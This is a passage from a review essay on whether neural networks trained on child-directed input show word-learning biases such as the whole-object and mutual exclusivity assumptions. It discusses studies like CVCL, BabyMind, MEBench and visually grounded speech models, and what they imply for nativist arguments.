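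Suppose the training program takes two tiny crops at random points in an image. If a dog covers 60% of a photograph, both crops land on the dog 36% of the time, and exactly one does 48% of the time. If a ball covers 5% of a head-camera frame, both land on the ball 0.25% of the time, and exactly one does 9.5% of the time. The program would then match the ball with its surroundings 38 times as often as with itself. Real crops are larger and often contain both the ball and its surroundings, but that doesn't separate the two either.

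Experimental results differ on how harmful this is. *Demystifying Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (2020) reports that aggressive cropping makes networks worse at telling objects apart unless each training picture centres on one object. *Object-aware Contrastive Learning for Debiased Scene Representation* (2021) similarly describes networks that mix up the features of an object with those of its neighbours and background. But *Revisiting Contrastive Methods for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Representations* (2021) finds that the method works well on pictures of whole scenes too.

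The networks that Orhan and Lake trained on head-camera video were more sensitive to backgrounds than a network trained on ImageNet. In one test, a simple classifier learned to name 50 objects filmed against six backgrounds and then had to name them against five new ones, so a network that represented only the background would do no better than guessing. The head-camera networks did worse than the ImageNet one. Cropping may not be the whole reason, because networks trained on small subsets of ImageNet were also more sensitive to backgrounds. Orhan and Lake suggest that a network has to see objects against many different backgrounds before it can separate the objects from the backgrounds, and one child's home offers few.

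Even so, the head-camera networks learned a good deal about where things are. Orhan and Lake trained a classifier on frames labelled with what was in view but not where it was, then mapped the regions that contributed to each label. The maps for "basket", "car", "cat" and "foot" were reasonably accurate in many cases, though some missed small objects or spread onto neighbouring ones. Since "cat" is among these words, CVCL's trouble with it may come more from what Sam's parents said than from its vision. Orhan and Lake conclude that an innate ability to divide a scene into objects may be unnecessary, but leave open whether networks can match human understanding of objects without a stronger bias.

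### Object grouping in larger networks

Networks trained on large collections of photographs show more clearly which ingredient matters. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (Li, Salehi and colleagues, 2025) trained a small program, called a probe, to tell whether two image patches belong to the same object from the network's embeddings of them alone. Always answering "different" would be right 72.6% of the time.

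The probe was right 90.2% of the time for a network trained with DINO, a method that matches altered copies of a picture, including crops. It reached 82.9% for CLIP and 76.3% for a masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden patches. All these networks divide pictures into patches, so that division alone doesn't produce the grouping. The training objective seems to matter much more. Li and colleagues found that removing the grouping information from a network made it perform worse, which suggests that the network uses it.

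*Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (Singal, 2026) found that the grouping depends partly on distance. The probe classified two patches of the same object as belonging together 97.5% of the time for objects covering two to four patches, but only 61.6% of the time for the largest objects. It was also more likely to treat two objects as one if they were of the same kind. It grouped a part with its whole, such as a handle with a mug, as readily as it grouped any two patches on the whole.

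If an image encoder represents a handle and a mug as one thing, a new word for the mug may well cover the whole mug. This would be a visual bias towards whole objects, much like the one infants may have before they learn words. But neither study tested words or included a network trained on a child's video. The probes also learned from pictures in which people had outlined the objects, so they show only that the information is available to a learner trained to find it.

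### Giving the network objects

Another approach is to divide the scene for the network and test whether this helps it learn words. Vong and Lake did this in 2020 with scenes of up to four handwritten digits, each in its own quarter of the picture. Their network processed the quarters separately and received a list of words for the digits, in no useful order. It learned only to judge whether a list and a scene matched. It scored each word by its best-matching quarter, then multiplied these scores together.

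With enough examples, the network picked the right digit out of four over 90% of the time, even in new handwriting. The training examples did not indicate which word went with which quarter. However, dividing the scene into quarters built in the whole-object assumption, since each quarter contained one whole digit. Vong and Lake report that the network could learn without this division but needed more examples.

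In June 2026, Silva and colleagues applied a similar idea to Sam's recordings. Their network, BabyMind, keeps CVCL's training on whole frames and adds a second route that works as follows:

1. A separate segmentation model, which divides pictures into regions, proposes up to 24 regions in each frame. BabyMind discards those that cover less than 1% of the frame. If none are left, it uses up to four prominent patches.
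2. BabyMind averages the visual features within each region to get an embedding for it.
3. It links similar regions across a few frames from the same utterance. Each linked series, called an object file, represents one thing over time.
4. It compares the utterance with all the object files, plus an empty option in case the parent is talking about something out of view.
5. It pulls the embedding of the whole frame towards the object file that best matches the utterance.

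For the comparison in step 4, BabyMind describes both the utterance and each object file by how closely they resemble 64 learned prototypes. If aᵣ is the similarity between the utterance and object file r, the score for the whole set is:

score = τ log Σᵣ exp(aᵣ / τ)

With τ at 0.05, as in BabyMind, this score is close to the highest similarity in the set. For example, three object files with similarities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 get a score of 0.60, while their average is 0.37. An utterance about a ball can therefore match a scene well if just one thing in it is a ball. Training uses these scores in a contrastive loss like CVCL's.

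Silva and colleagues tested BabyMind and a retrained CVCL on the 15 categories that do not overlap, with 100 trials for each. They also removed parts of BabyMind one at a time.

| Version | Correct, % |
|---|---|
| CVCL | 70.2 |
| BabyMind | 72.8 |
| Without matching utterances to object files | 70.3 |
| Without pulling the frame towards the best object file | 71.2 |
| Without linking regions over time | 72.1 |
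| Without keeping each object file consistent across frames | 72.5 |

Accuracy rose by 13 points for "basket" and "foot" and by 8 points for "hand", the three words on which CVCL had been least accurate. These things are often small or partly hidden, which may be why separating them from the rest of the frame helped. But accuracy fell from 86% to 75% for "ball", and by four points each for "puzzle" and "table". Silva and colleagues suggest that inaccurate regions interfere with words that CVCL already recognizes well from the whole frame.

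The overall gain of 2.6 points is weak evidence. With 1,500 trials, each score has a standard error of about 1.2 points from the choice of trials alone. Each network was also trained only once, and another run with different random starting weights might give a larger gain or none. Differences of less than a point between versions are even weaker evidence. On photographs against a white background, BabyMind scored 35.4% and CVCL 34.3%.

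If the gain is real, it may come from the extra frames rather than from objects. BabyMind compares each utterance with several frames at once, which helps if the ball appears a moment after somebody mentions it. No version used the extra frames without dividing them into regions, so the experiment cannot separate the two benefits.

The gain also doesn't show that BabyMind connects words with whole objects, because it is still tested on choosing between frames. A network that learns to ignore helpful backgrounds could even score lower on such a test. The regions also come from a segmentation model that did not learn from Sam's video, and some may not cover a whole object. BabyMind is best understood as a model of a child who can see objects before learning words for them, as infants seem to. On that reading, it is surprising that the objects helped so little.

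### Colour, size and texture

A network could also mistake the name of an object for the name of its colour or texture. In *Benchmarking Attribute Discrimination in Infant-Scale Vision-Language Models*, Batsell, Tsutsui and Wen (2025) generated 7,236 pictures of 67 kinds of object in nine colours, three sizes and two textures. Some pictures showed objects in unusual colours, such as a blue apple.

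In one test, the researchers averaged the embeddings of, say, green cups and checked whether another green cup's embedding was closer to this average than to the averages for other colours. CVCL did poorly on colour and about as well as other networks on texture. It distinguished sizes better than networks trained on pictures from the web.

In another test, the network had to match a picture to a phrase such as "red cup". CVCL performed at chance for every colour, although Sam's parents often used colour words, while CLIP was almost always right. The researchers did not test texture words because "bumpy" and "rough" never occur in the transcripts.

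CVCL's failure with "red" comes from its vision rather than from a preference for naming objects. A child who takes "red" to mean "cup" can still see that the cup is red, but CVCL hardly distinguishes colours even without words. A network trained on SAYCam video without any language had the same weakness. DINO may contribute, because it randomly changes the colours in the copies of an image that it matches, but it can't be the full explanation, since a DINO network trained on ImageNet did much better. Because CVCL barely distinguishes colours, it is also unlikely to have taken "ball" to mean "red".

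CVCL could distinguish objects by size but mostly failed to connect the differences with words. It was right 41.3% of the time with "huge", 23.2% with "tiny", 17.4% with "little" and 17.0% with "big", when guessing would give 25%. In these pictures, size meant how much of the picture the object filled, but when a parent calls a truck big, it may be across the road and fill very little of the frame. This mismatch is a simpler explanation for the results than a tendency to attach words to things and not to their properties, which would look similar.

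### Whole objects and parts in current models

A search of preprints up to early December 2026 found no direct test of whether current vision-language models take a new word to name a whole object or a part. *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) listed the whole-object bias but tested only the shape bias. A dissertation, *Visually Grounded Speech Models for Low-resource Languages and Cognitive Modelling* (2024), recommended studying the whole-object bias in future work.

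Older results show that a model can recognize both a whole and a part without linking them correctly. *When are Lemons Purple?* (2022) describes how CLIP tends to mix up the properties of things that appear together, for example by calling a lemon purple when an eggplant is beside it. CLIP made the same kind of error when it completed sentences such as "In this picture, the plant has" with the name of a part. Newer models are much better at finding a named object. In the location test by Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-VL was right 90.8% of the time, slightly more often than the adults.

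The closest recent evidence comes from a study by Tür and colleagues, in which an object's new name depended more on its parts than on the background. After many parts were removed, the models' ratings fell to between 1 and 2 on a seven-point scale, so the models did not treat the name as a label for the background. They could still have treated it as a name for one part, because that part may have been among those removed.

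The instructions also introduced each name with the words "Let's call the object in this image", so the models did not have to guess that it named an object. A fair test would need a more neutral introduction, like "This is my blicket", which Soja's experimenter used with two-year-olds.

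## Whether networks come to expect one name for each object

When a child who knows the word "cup" is shown a cup and tongs and asked for the "dax", the child usually hands over the tongs. Researchers have given networks versions of this test since 2019, and the results seem to conflict. Some networks choose the cup far more often than the tongs, and others choose the tongs more often than chance. Much of the difference comes from how a network represents a word or object that was not in its training data.

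### A hundred words and a hundred objects

Gandhi and Lake (2019), in *Mutual exclusivity as a challenge for deep neural networks*, reduced the test to its simplest form. They paired 100 words with 100 objects at random, so that each object had exactly one name. Their networks had an input unit for each word and an output unit for each object. A network received a word and produced a probability for every object. The researchers trained it on 90 pairs, then tested it with the other ten words.

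The network cannot know which of the ten remaining objects a new word names. But in all 90 examples each object had only one name, so a learner who noticed this would choose one of the ten objects that had none. Gandhi and Lake measured this by adding up the probability that the network gave to those ten objects:

ME score = average over the new words of Σ P(object | new word), summed over the unnamed objects

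A learner who always rules out named objects scores 1, and one who always chooses a named object scores 0. A network that spreads its probability evenly over the 100 objects scores 0.1, because ten of them have no name.

Gandhi and Lake trained more than 400 networks with different sizes, training algorithms and penalties. Almost all had scores that started near 0.1 and fell towards zero as they learned the 90 pairs, so they came to prefer objects that already had names. Training on thousands of pairs did not help. Scores also fell to zero, within a few training steps, for networks that turn a sequence of words into a sequence of objects. Only a penalty for overconfident predictions kept the score at its starting level, but it made the network less confident in its predictions for the words it had learned.

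### Why a new word gets an old object

The networks turned their scores for the objects into probabilities with a formula called the softmax. If zₖ is the score for object k, then:

P(object k) = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Training reduces the loss, −log P(correct object). The slope of the loss with respect to each score is:

∂loss/∂zₖ = P(object k) − 1 for the correct object

∂loss/∂zₖ = P(object k) for every other object

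Each step moves the scores against these slopes, so the correct object's score rises and all the others fall. An object whose name never comes up is never the correct one, so its score only falls.

Suppose a network has to learn the words "ball" and "cup", and a pair of tongs is also present but never named. Given a word, the network scores each object by adding two numbers. One measures the link between that word and the object, and the other measures how often the object is the right answer for any word. All the numbers start at zero, and each training step subtracts the full gradient from each. The new word "dax" has no links yet, so its probabilities depend only on how often each object has been the right answer.

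| Training so far | P(ball given "dax") | P(cup given "dax") | P(tongs given "dax") |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| "Ball" once | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| "Ball" and "cup" once each | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| "Ball" and "cup" twice each | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.14 |

The cup's probability falls when the word is "ball" and recovers when the word is "cup", while the tongs' probability falls every time. If the network then had to choose between the cup and the tongs for "dax", it would choose the cup.

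Gandhi and Lake also tried removing the part of the score that does not depend on the word, but this did not reliably produce mutual exclusivity. This is probably because training gives the already named objects larger weights. An arbitrary new word then gives some of them very high scores, and the softmax assigns the most probability to the highest score.

The network's prediction is reasonable given its training, in which the tongs were never the right answer, but it fails because the test breaks that pattern. Whether this is a serious weakness depends on how often a learner meets new things, so Gandhi and Lake measured this rate in standard datasets. They went through the ImageNet photographs one at a time, making some categories much more common than others. The chance that the next picture came from an unseen category stayed above 5% for about 112,000 pictures. A network learning from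 the same pictures gave all the unseen categories a combined probability below 5% after about 9,000.

They found a similar mismatch in translation. For the first 37,000 pairs of sentences, when an English sentence contained a word that had not appeared before, its German translation usually did too. A learner still meeting new words would therefore benefit from matching them with new meanings.

### Making words compete

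In these networks, the objects compete for each word. Making the words compete for each object has the opposite effect. Suppose the network in the example instead sees an object and predicts its name, with the same arithmetic but the roles of words and objects exchanged. After two rounds of training on the ball and the cup, the probability of "dax" is 0.14 for the tongs and 0.06 for each of the others. Training lowered this probability for every object, but most for the ball and the cup, which have other names. If the network picks the object most likely to be called "dax", it picks the tongs.

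Gulordava, Brochhagen and Boleda (2020), in *Deep daxes*, tested both kinds of competition in networks that learn embeddings for words and objects. Training drew together the embeddings of a word and an object from the same scene. Competition among objects also pushed the word away from other objects picked at random, while competition among words pushed the object away from other words.

The researchers also compared two ways for a network to choose an object. It could pick the object whose embedding was most similar to the word's, or it could estimate how likely a speaker would be to use that word for each object, as Fazly and colleagues had done in their model. The second method lets words compete when the network chooses, even if they did not compete in training.

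One dataset came from 620 utterances to children, each with a list of the objects present. In the test, the network heard a new word and chose between a new object and two familiar ones. The other dataset had about 30,000 captioned photographs. The researchers removed all dogs and all words for dogs from the training examples, then tested the network on photographs containing dogs.

| Competition in training | Utterances, by similarity | Utterances, by likely name | Photographs, by similarity | Photographs, by likely name |
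|---|---|---|---|---|
| Among objects | 37% | 80% | 44% | 59% |
| Among words | 67% | 78% | 54% | 54% |
| Both | 87% | 90% | 80% | 79% |
| Guessing | 33% | 33% | 45% | 45% |

Networks with competition only among objects performed at chance when the choice was based on similarity, but did much better when it took into account what a speaker would say. With photographs, competition among words alone did not produce a strong result. Gulordava and colleagues suggest that competition among objects helps the network tell similar-looking objects apart, which it must do before it can rule any of them out.

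The test words and objects were not entirely new to the networks, because the researchers let them appear in training as examples of what does not match. A network could therefore learn that "dax" is not the name of the ball before it was asked for a dax, whereas a child who has never heard "dax" has had no such training. *Cross-Situational Word Learning With Multimodal Neural Networks* (Vong and Lake, 2022) questions whether success after such training counts as mutual exclusivity. The same objection applies to the example with the tongs, where "dax" lost probability at every step. Gulordava and colleagues included these examples because the positions of new items would otherwise depend only on their random starting values.

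### Seven experiments on one kind of network

Vong and Lake tested two contrastive networks on seven findings about how people learn words. One network compared all the words in a trial with all the objects together, matching each word to its most similar object. The other treated every word-object pair as a match. In most of the experiments, both saw each trial only once, as people do.

The networks reproduced four of the findings. They learned roughly as many words as Yu and Smith's students from the same number of exposures, and did worse when each trial had more words and objects. They could remember a word from one clear example, unless that example came at the very start of training. They also extended words to objects of similar shape in other colours or textures. Finally, a version of the first network learned the names of handwritten digits without earlier visual training.

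All three failures involved mutual exclusivity. For the standard test, the researchers first taught the networks ten words. They then presented a new word with a new object and a familiar one, and adjusted the weights once. When the networks later had to choose between the new object and a different familiar object, both networks chose the new one. This does not require mutual exclusivity, because the new word had never occurred with that familiar object.

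In the harder test, the familiar object was the one that had been present when the new word appeared. The first network chose the new object 75% of the time, while the second chose at random. But the first network succeeded only with some training settings, such as certain learning rates.

The second failure involved an experiment by Kachergis and colleagues (2012). Adults learned names for six objects, then saw each object beside a new one while hearing the familiar name and a new word. After only three such trials, they connected the new word with the new object. With more trials, they also began to accept that each word might name both objects. Vong and Lake's first network connected the new word equally with the new and familiar objects. Their second network learned all four pairings of word and object.

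The third failure concerned words of unequal frequency. Hendrickson and Perfors (2019) found that adults learned about twice as many words of a given frequency when a few other words were very common. They argued that people learn the common words early and can then rule out the objects those words name when learning other words. The first network did equally well with and without very common words, and the second did poorly in both cases.

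Vong and Lake suggest that adding a single bias towards exclusivity during learning might fix all three failures. They also point out that their networks were close to the simplest of their kind, so the results are a lower bound on what such networks can do.

### Learning the rule from many small tasks

A network can learn to use exclusivity if it is trained on many short word-learning tasks. Brenden Lake trained a network this way in *Compositional generalization through meta sequence-to-sequence learning* (2019). Each task matched four invented words with four meanings, such as colours. The network received the meanings of three words and had to translate sequences that also contained the fourth.

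There are 24 ways to match four words one-to-one with four meanings. Lake used 19 for training and five for testing. Because the matches changed between episodes, the network had to infer which meaning was missing rather than memorize what "dax" means. It answered every test question correctly.

This avoids the problem in Gandhi and Lake's experiment, where the unnamed objects were wrong answers at every training step. Because every meaning here is sometimes the missing one, training does not permanently lower any meaning's probability. The network learns a general fact about vocabularies from many small ones, much as the learner in Kemp's models learns about bags of marbles in general.

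However, this shows only that a network can learn the strategy when training constantly rewards it. Children do not learn words from thousands of puzzles with exactly one name left over. If the episodes had often given two words the same meaning, the network would presumably have learned to expect that. Gandhi and Lake also note that nobody had shown that exclusivity learned this way helps a network learn further words faster.

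### Networks that learn from speech and pictures

Networks that receive recorded speech can place a new word in their embedding space without having trained on it, because they calculate its embedding from the sound, using weights learned from other words. A network that reads written words usually has a separate embedding for each word, so a new word starts at a random position.

In *Visually Grounded Speech Models Have a Mutual Exclusivity Bias*, Nortje, Oneaţă and colleagues (2024) trained such a network on 13 familiar words, such as "elephant" and "clock", using about 18,000 recordings of the words and 94,000 photographs. They then tested it on 20 new words. For example, they played the word "guitar" and had the network choose between a picture of a guitar and a picture of something familiar. Unlike Gulordava and colleagues, they never used the new words or objects as wrong examples in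 training.

The tested versions of the network differed in how much earlier experience they had. Some had already learned to process speech or pictures from unlabeled recordings or photographs.

| Earlier experience | Familiar words, % correct | New words, % choosing the new object |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.9 | 57.3 |
| Speech | 75.8 | 55.9 |
| Pictures | 85.9 | 59.3 |
| Both | 83.2 | 60.3 |

All four chose the new object reliably more often than the 50% expected from guessing, but their preference was much weaker than that of Markman and Wachtel's three-year-olds, who chose it 80% of the time. Replacing the loss function with one similar to CVCL's raised the rate from 60.3% to 63.9%. The earlier experience with pictures came from ImageNet, so the network had probably seen some of the "new" objects before, but without their names. Children also often see an object many times before they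 hear its name.

Nortje and colleagues ran several controls on these networks. For the version with both kinds of experience, the results were as follows:

- With a familiar word, it chose the familiar object 82.9% of the time, so it did not simply prefer new pictures.
- With a new word and two new objects, it chose the right one 49.9% of the time, so it had not secretly learned the new words.
- With a new word and a new object that did not match, such as "ball" and a guitar, it still chose the new object 58.4% of the time.

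Results varied widely between words. Given the spoken word "bus" and a choice between a bus and a boat, the network chose the boat 91% of the time. The two words begin with the same sound, and the network gave them similar embeddings. The preference for new objects was strongest early in training and fell to 56.8% after 60 passes through the data. In children the effect grows with age and vocabulary, but this network never learned more than 13 words, so the two trends are hard to compare.

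### Where new words and pictures land

The preference for matching a new word to a new picture comes from the layout of the embedding space. Contrastive training gathers each familiar word and its pictures into a tight cluster, far from the other clusters. Training never pulls a new word or a new picture into a cluster, so both tend to land between the clusters. A new word is therefore closer, on average, to a new picture than to a familiar one.

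For example, suppose the clusters for boats, cats and clocks lie in the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The network has never trained on guitars, and both the word "guitar" and a picture of a guitar land in the middle, at (1, 1, 1). The word's cosine similarity is 1 with the picture of the guitar and 1/√3, or about 0.58, with a picture of a boat, so the network chooses the guitar.

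Now suppose the network places the word "bus" at (3, 1, 1), because it sounds like "boat", and places a picture of a bus at (1, 1, 1). The word's similarity is 0.87 to the bus and 0.90 to the boat, so the network chooses the boat.

The arrangement is less tidy in real networks. In *The mutual exclusivity bias of bilingual visually grounded speech models*, Oneaţă, Nortje and colleagues (2025) found that all the spoken words lay on one side of the space and all the pictures on the other, though the familiar words and pictures were arranged in matching ways. The new items varied much less overall than the familiar ones, and new items of different kinds overlapped, as one would expect if they shared the region in between.

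This explains why these networks behave so differently from Gandhi and Lake's, in which each object had its own output unit and training only lowered the weights for an unnamed object. Here, the same encoder processes every picture, so the position it gives a picture of a guitar reflects what the network learned from other pictures, such as those of boats.

It also suggests that the networks are not following a rule that each object has one name. They match unfamiliar words with unfamiliar pictures, which resembles the proposal by Golinkoff and colleagues that children match new words to things without names. The network scores each picture separately, so it can select the guitar without first ruling out the boat. A closer test would use two equally new objects and name only one of them beforehand, as Diesendruck and Markson did.

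### Two names for every object

Oneaţă and colleagues also trained networks on two languages, so that each familiar object had two names. Chan and Monaghan note in *Flexible Use of Word Learning Strategies* that bilingual children are more willing than monolingual children to accept two names for an object. If networks learn to expect as many names per object as their training contains, those trained on two languages should show a much weaker preference for the new object.

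These networks used newer speech and image encoders, and training changed only the layers connecting them. They scored at least 98.5% at recognizing familiar words. The table shows how often they chose the new object when they heard a new word.

| Language of the test | That language only | With English | With French | With Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66.2% | | 65.7% | 63.5% |
| French | 67.6% | 66.8% | | 69.4% |
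| Dutch | 67.3% | 63.5% | 65.7% | |

Adding a language lowered the preference in five of six cases, but only slightly. Each figure is an average over five training runs with a standard error of about one or two points, and every difference is smaller than two standard errors.

The researchers also ran significance tests on networks of three sizes. They report that the preference was significantly "stronger" in the bilingual networks in 9 of 18 comparisons, and that another 6 differed "in the expected direction" without reaching significance. "Stronger" is almost certainly a slip for "weaker", because it contradicts the rest of the paper. The researchers expected a weaker preference in bilingual networks, and the abstract that Oneaţă and colleagues published at the Interspeech conference also describes a generally weaker one.

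The evidence for a bilingual effect is mixed. Nortje's 2024 dissertation, *Visually Grounded Speech Models for Low-resource Languages and Cognitive Modelling*, reports that training on several languages did not affect the preference in the way it does in children. Oneaţă and colleagues found a small drop in the preference. Pictures of familiar things lay closer together in their bilingual networks, which they tentatively suggest made new pictures easier to confuse with familiar ones.

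Learning a second language had little effect on the networks' preference for new objects. The bilingual networks learned two names for every familiar object and placed the two names so close together that a simple program could match translations over 97% of the time. They still chose the new object in about two thirds of trials, so their preference cannot depend on having learned that objects have only one name. The position of new items between the familiar clusters explains it better, because learning a second name for a boat does not make a guitar more familiar.

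### Vision-language models

In *MEBench*, Thai, Stojanov and colleagues (2025) gave a similar test to larger models that take pictures and text. They generated realistic pictures of rooms with toys, such as a toy car or dog, and added one of 64 abstract objects designed to resemble nothing the models knew. They then asked the model a question such as "Where is the dax?", and it had to mark an object in the picture.

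The researchers counted only trials in which the model had correctly found the familiar objects. If N is the share of answers that marked the new object and K the share that marked a familiar one, the score is:

ME = (N − K) / (N + K)

Converted back into percentages, these scores show how often each model marked the new object, out of the times it marked either that object or one of the toys.

| Model | One familiar object | Two familiar objects |
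|---|---|---|
| CogVLM | 74% | 53% |
| F-LMM | 63% | 36% |
| LISA | 51% | 29% |
| Sa2VA | 48% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47% | 29% |
| OMG-LLaVA | 44% | 16% |
| Guessing | 50% | 33% |

Only CogVLM and F-LMM clearly favoured the new object when there was one familiar object, and most models did no better than chance. Thai and colleagues report that scores dropped sharply when a second familiar object was added, but some drop is unavoidable because there are more wrong objects to choose. If CogVLM's bias towards the new object over each familiar one had stayed as strong, it would have marked the new object 58% of the time, close to the actual 53%.

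Gemini's figures are hard to interpret because it marked nothing in nearly 90% of cases. Thai and colleagues attribute this to training that discourages it from making things up. In a test of exclusivity, a child who says she doesn't know what a dax is hasn't failed in the same way as one who hands over the familiar cup.

All the models improved when the prompt listed the objects, for example as "a dog, a cat, and a dax". Such a list implies that the dax is neither the dog nor the cat, so the model doesn't have to assume this. The improvement suggests that the models could rule out the objects with known names, but did not assume by default that a new word names a different object.

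These models are well behind the strongest ones of late 2026, and nobody seems to have published a comparable test of models released in 2026. The nearest evidence comes from Tür and colleagues, who found that five somewhat older models used a new name less readily for familiar things than for invented ones. Mutual exclusivity would produce this difference, but so would a strong tendency to call a chair "chair". The study did not ask the models to choose between a familiar object and a new one.

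### Models that only read text

Cacioli looked for mutual exclusivity in language models that had never received pictures. He trained 45 models of three sizes on about four million words of speech to American children. He then compared how they completed two short texts:

- "there is a ball and a cup. this is a"
- "there is a ball and a cup. that is a ball. this is a"

He reasoned that a model with mutual exclusivity should find "ball" less likely in the second text, because the ball already has its label. Instead, naming the ball made "ball" more likely in 85% to 100% of cases, depending on the model's size and how long it was trained. The effect was weaker in models that were better at predicting speech to children, but on average it never reversed.

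The training data explain this well. Parents repeat themselves, as in "That's a ball. See the ball?" When one of the nine nouns that Cacioli examined appeared, it came up again within three sentences 36% of the time. Only 524 of nearly 894,000 sentences contained two or more of these nouns, many of them in phrases such as "kitty cat". The models therefore had little opportunity to learn that people often name one thing and then another.

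But this result is weak evidence about mutual exclusivity. Unlike the test with the cup and tongs, this test contains no new word and no object without a name. To predict "cup", a model must assume that "this" and "that" refer to different things and that the speaker is going through the two objects in turn, so the result is good evidence about how these models follow a conversation. A speaker who calls the same ball "ball" twice has not given it two names, so a learner who firmly believed that each object has one name could still expect the repetition.

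Cacioli's other test used invented words, in texts of the form "there is a dog and a wug. the dax is the". He counted a completion as consistent with exclusivity if the model found "dax" more likely than "dog", which happened for an average of 2.7 of 8 items. When he removed the dog from the text and left only the wug, the average rose to 6.0 of 8. The models were responding to the similarity between invented words, whose embeddings he had made by slightly altering those of rare nouns. This check would be useful in other studies, because a preference that remains without the familiar object cannot come from ruling that object out.

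Cacioli suggests that a learner may need referents as well as text to develop mutual exclusivity. He acknowledges that this rests on comparing different studies, since nobody has trained the same model with and without pictures and given both versions the same test. Referents alone are not enough, because Gandhi and Lake's networks matched words to objects and still learned to avoid unnamed objects.

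## What the network results mean for nativist accounts

Nativism is the view that some of the knowledge or constraints people use in learning are inborn. One argument for it is that children could not learn words otherwise. Results from CVCL, the network that Vong and colleagues trained on one boy's recordings, cast doubt on one step of that argument. How much this matters depends on the kind of nativism.

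### The learnability argument

Applied to words, the argument runs as follows:

1. What a child sees and hears when she meets a new word fits too many meanings.
2. A learner without strong constraints on what words can mean would therefore fail to find the right ones.
3. Children do find the right ones.
4. So children have strong constraints on what words can mean.
5. They could not have learned these constraints, so the constraints are innate.

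Philosophers call this kind of reasoning a poverty-of-the-stimulus argument. Critics object that all learning goes beyond the evidence. Someone who has eaten a few curries can recognize a new one, and nobody thinks people have an inborn system for learning about curry. Margolis and Laurence, in *In Defense of Nativism*, reply that the argument must also show that general-purpose learning would fail at the task.

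Step 2 makes that claim, and CVCL tests it directly. The network learned to match many of the words Sam heard with things around him, although its designers gave it no constraints on what words can mean. If step 2 is false, step 4 no longer follows, but it could still be true. Children may have constraints even if they could learn words without them. Warstadt and Bowman (2022), in *What Artificial Neural Networks Can Tell Us About Human Language Acquisition*, give a reason to expect this in some cases: someone born with crucial knowledge has an advantage over someone who has to acquire it.

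CVCL's results don't challenge step 1, because everything it received about the word "ball" also fits the surface of a ball, or Quine's brief temporal stages of one. A defender of the argument can therefore ask what counts as finding the right meaning. If picking out the frame with a ball in it is enough, CVCL often succeeds, and its results count strongly against step 2. But if the learner must connect "ball" with whole balls and not with their surfaces, nobody has shown that CVCL succeeds, and its results hardly count against step 2 at all.

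Step 5 needs separate evidence. Smith's toddlers learned to extend names by shape from only four invented words, so a learner can acquire a constraint from early words and apply it to later ones. This doesn't explain how children learn the early words. CVCL is relevant to that question because it started with no vocabulary.

Before such networks existed, people had to judge step 2 largely by intuition, and *What can linguistics and deep learning contribute to each other?* (2018) warns that intuitions about what is learnable may be unreliable. Jessica Sullivan, a psychologist who helped produce Sam's recordings, told Scientific American (*A Camera-Wearing Baby Taught an AI to Learn Words*) that she used to think nobody could learn a word's meaning without specific machinery built into the mind. She now accepts that "in at least one case, it is possible."

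### What counts as nativism

Some disagreements about networks come from different definitions of nativism. In *5 myths about learning and innateness*, Marcus (2022) defines a nativist as anyone who thinks that something nontrivial in the mind is innate. He points out that learning mechanisms have to come from somewhere, so at least one must be innate. By this definition, no network could count against nativism, because its designers always supply a way of learning before training starts.

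Margolis and Laurence write that both empiricists and nativists accept innate traits, and they quote Quine's remark that even the behaviorist is "knowingly and cheerfully up to his neck in innate mechanisms". In their view, the two sides disagree about what kind of mechanisms are innate. Empiricists propose a few general-purpose systems that learn about everything, while nativists propose many specialized ones, such as a system for learning language. *Nativism and empiricism in artificial intelligence* applies the same distinction to machines, separating starting states that have features specific to one domain from those that don't.

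The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition* notes that many people view neural networks as a form of radical empiricism. It places at the opposite end the theory that the mind consists of many modules, each of which evolved for a particular task and typically contains innate concepts. There are many positions between these two.

If only domain-specific innate features count as nativist, a network can be evidence against nativism, provided that its starting state is general. In a 2017 debate with Yann LeCun, who helped develop convolutional networks, Marcus disputed that these networks meet this condition. They treat a pattern the same way wherever it appears in a picture, which Marcus argued is innate knowledge. Buckner (2023) answers in *Moderate Empiricism and Machine Learning* that this assumption is not about any particular subject and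 also helps with non-spatial data. He is more suspicious of settings that engineers adjust for a single task, as they did in a program that plays the board game Go.

Most of CVCL passes Buckner's test. Its image filters apply to any picture, and contrastive learning can connect any two streams of data that occur together. The training assumes that parents tend to talk about what is in view, but this is an assumption about timing, not about what kinds of things words name. The clearest language-specific help comes from the transcripts, which supply each word as a separate unit.

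It is not always easy to tell whether a bias is specific to language. Warstadt and Bowman doubt that "language-specific" is a precise notion. Chomsky proposed an inborn preference for hierarchical structure to explain grammar, for example, but people also organize music hierarchically. Mutual exclusivity raises the same problem. Three-year-olds behaved similarly when given facts instead of names, so whatever produces the effect may not be specific to words.

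### What the competing accounts predict

Researchers have proposed at least six accounts of what a child brings to word learning. Each suggests predictions about CVCL, though its proponents did not make them.

| Account | What the child brings | What it suggests about a network like CVCL |
|---|---|---|
| Innate constraints on words | Assumptions such as mutual exclusivity | It should learn very few words, or attach many to the wrong things |
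| Innate knowledge of objects (Spelke, Carey) | An expectation of solid, connected bodies | It should confuse things with their surroundings, and do better if given objects |
| Innate concepts (Fodor) | Basic concepts and ways to combine them | It may sort pictures, but cannot gain concepts that it could not already build |
| Constraints of open origin (Markman's later position) | Assumptions about words, innate or learned | It should learn poorly unless training gives it such assumptions |
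| Learned attention (Smith) | General-purpose learning | It should learn its first words without special biases, then develop them |
| Understanding of other minds (Bloom, Tomasello) | An ability to work out what people mean | It should go wrong when people talk about things other than what is in view |

CVCL is the strongest evidence that a learner can acquire a first set of concrete nouns without innate constraints on word meaning. The model attached some words to the wrong things, such as "hand" to sand, but nativists expected a learner without such constraints to do much worse.

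The network results are less of a problem for the claim that knowledge of objects is innate, because a network that learns words without constraints on words does not contradict it. Soja, Carey and Spelke attributed their two-year-olds' choices to what children understand about objects and substances, not to a rule about words. Marcus describes Spelke's theory as one in which inborn core knowledge helps a child acquire the rest.

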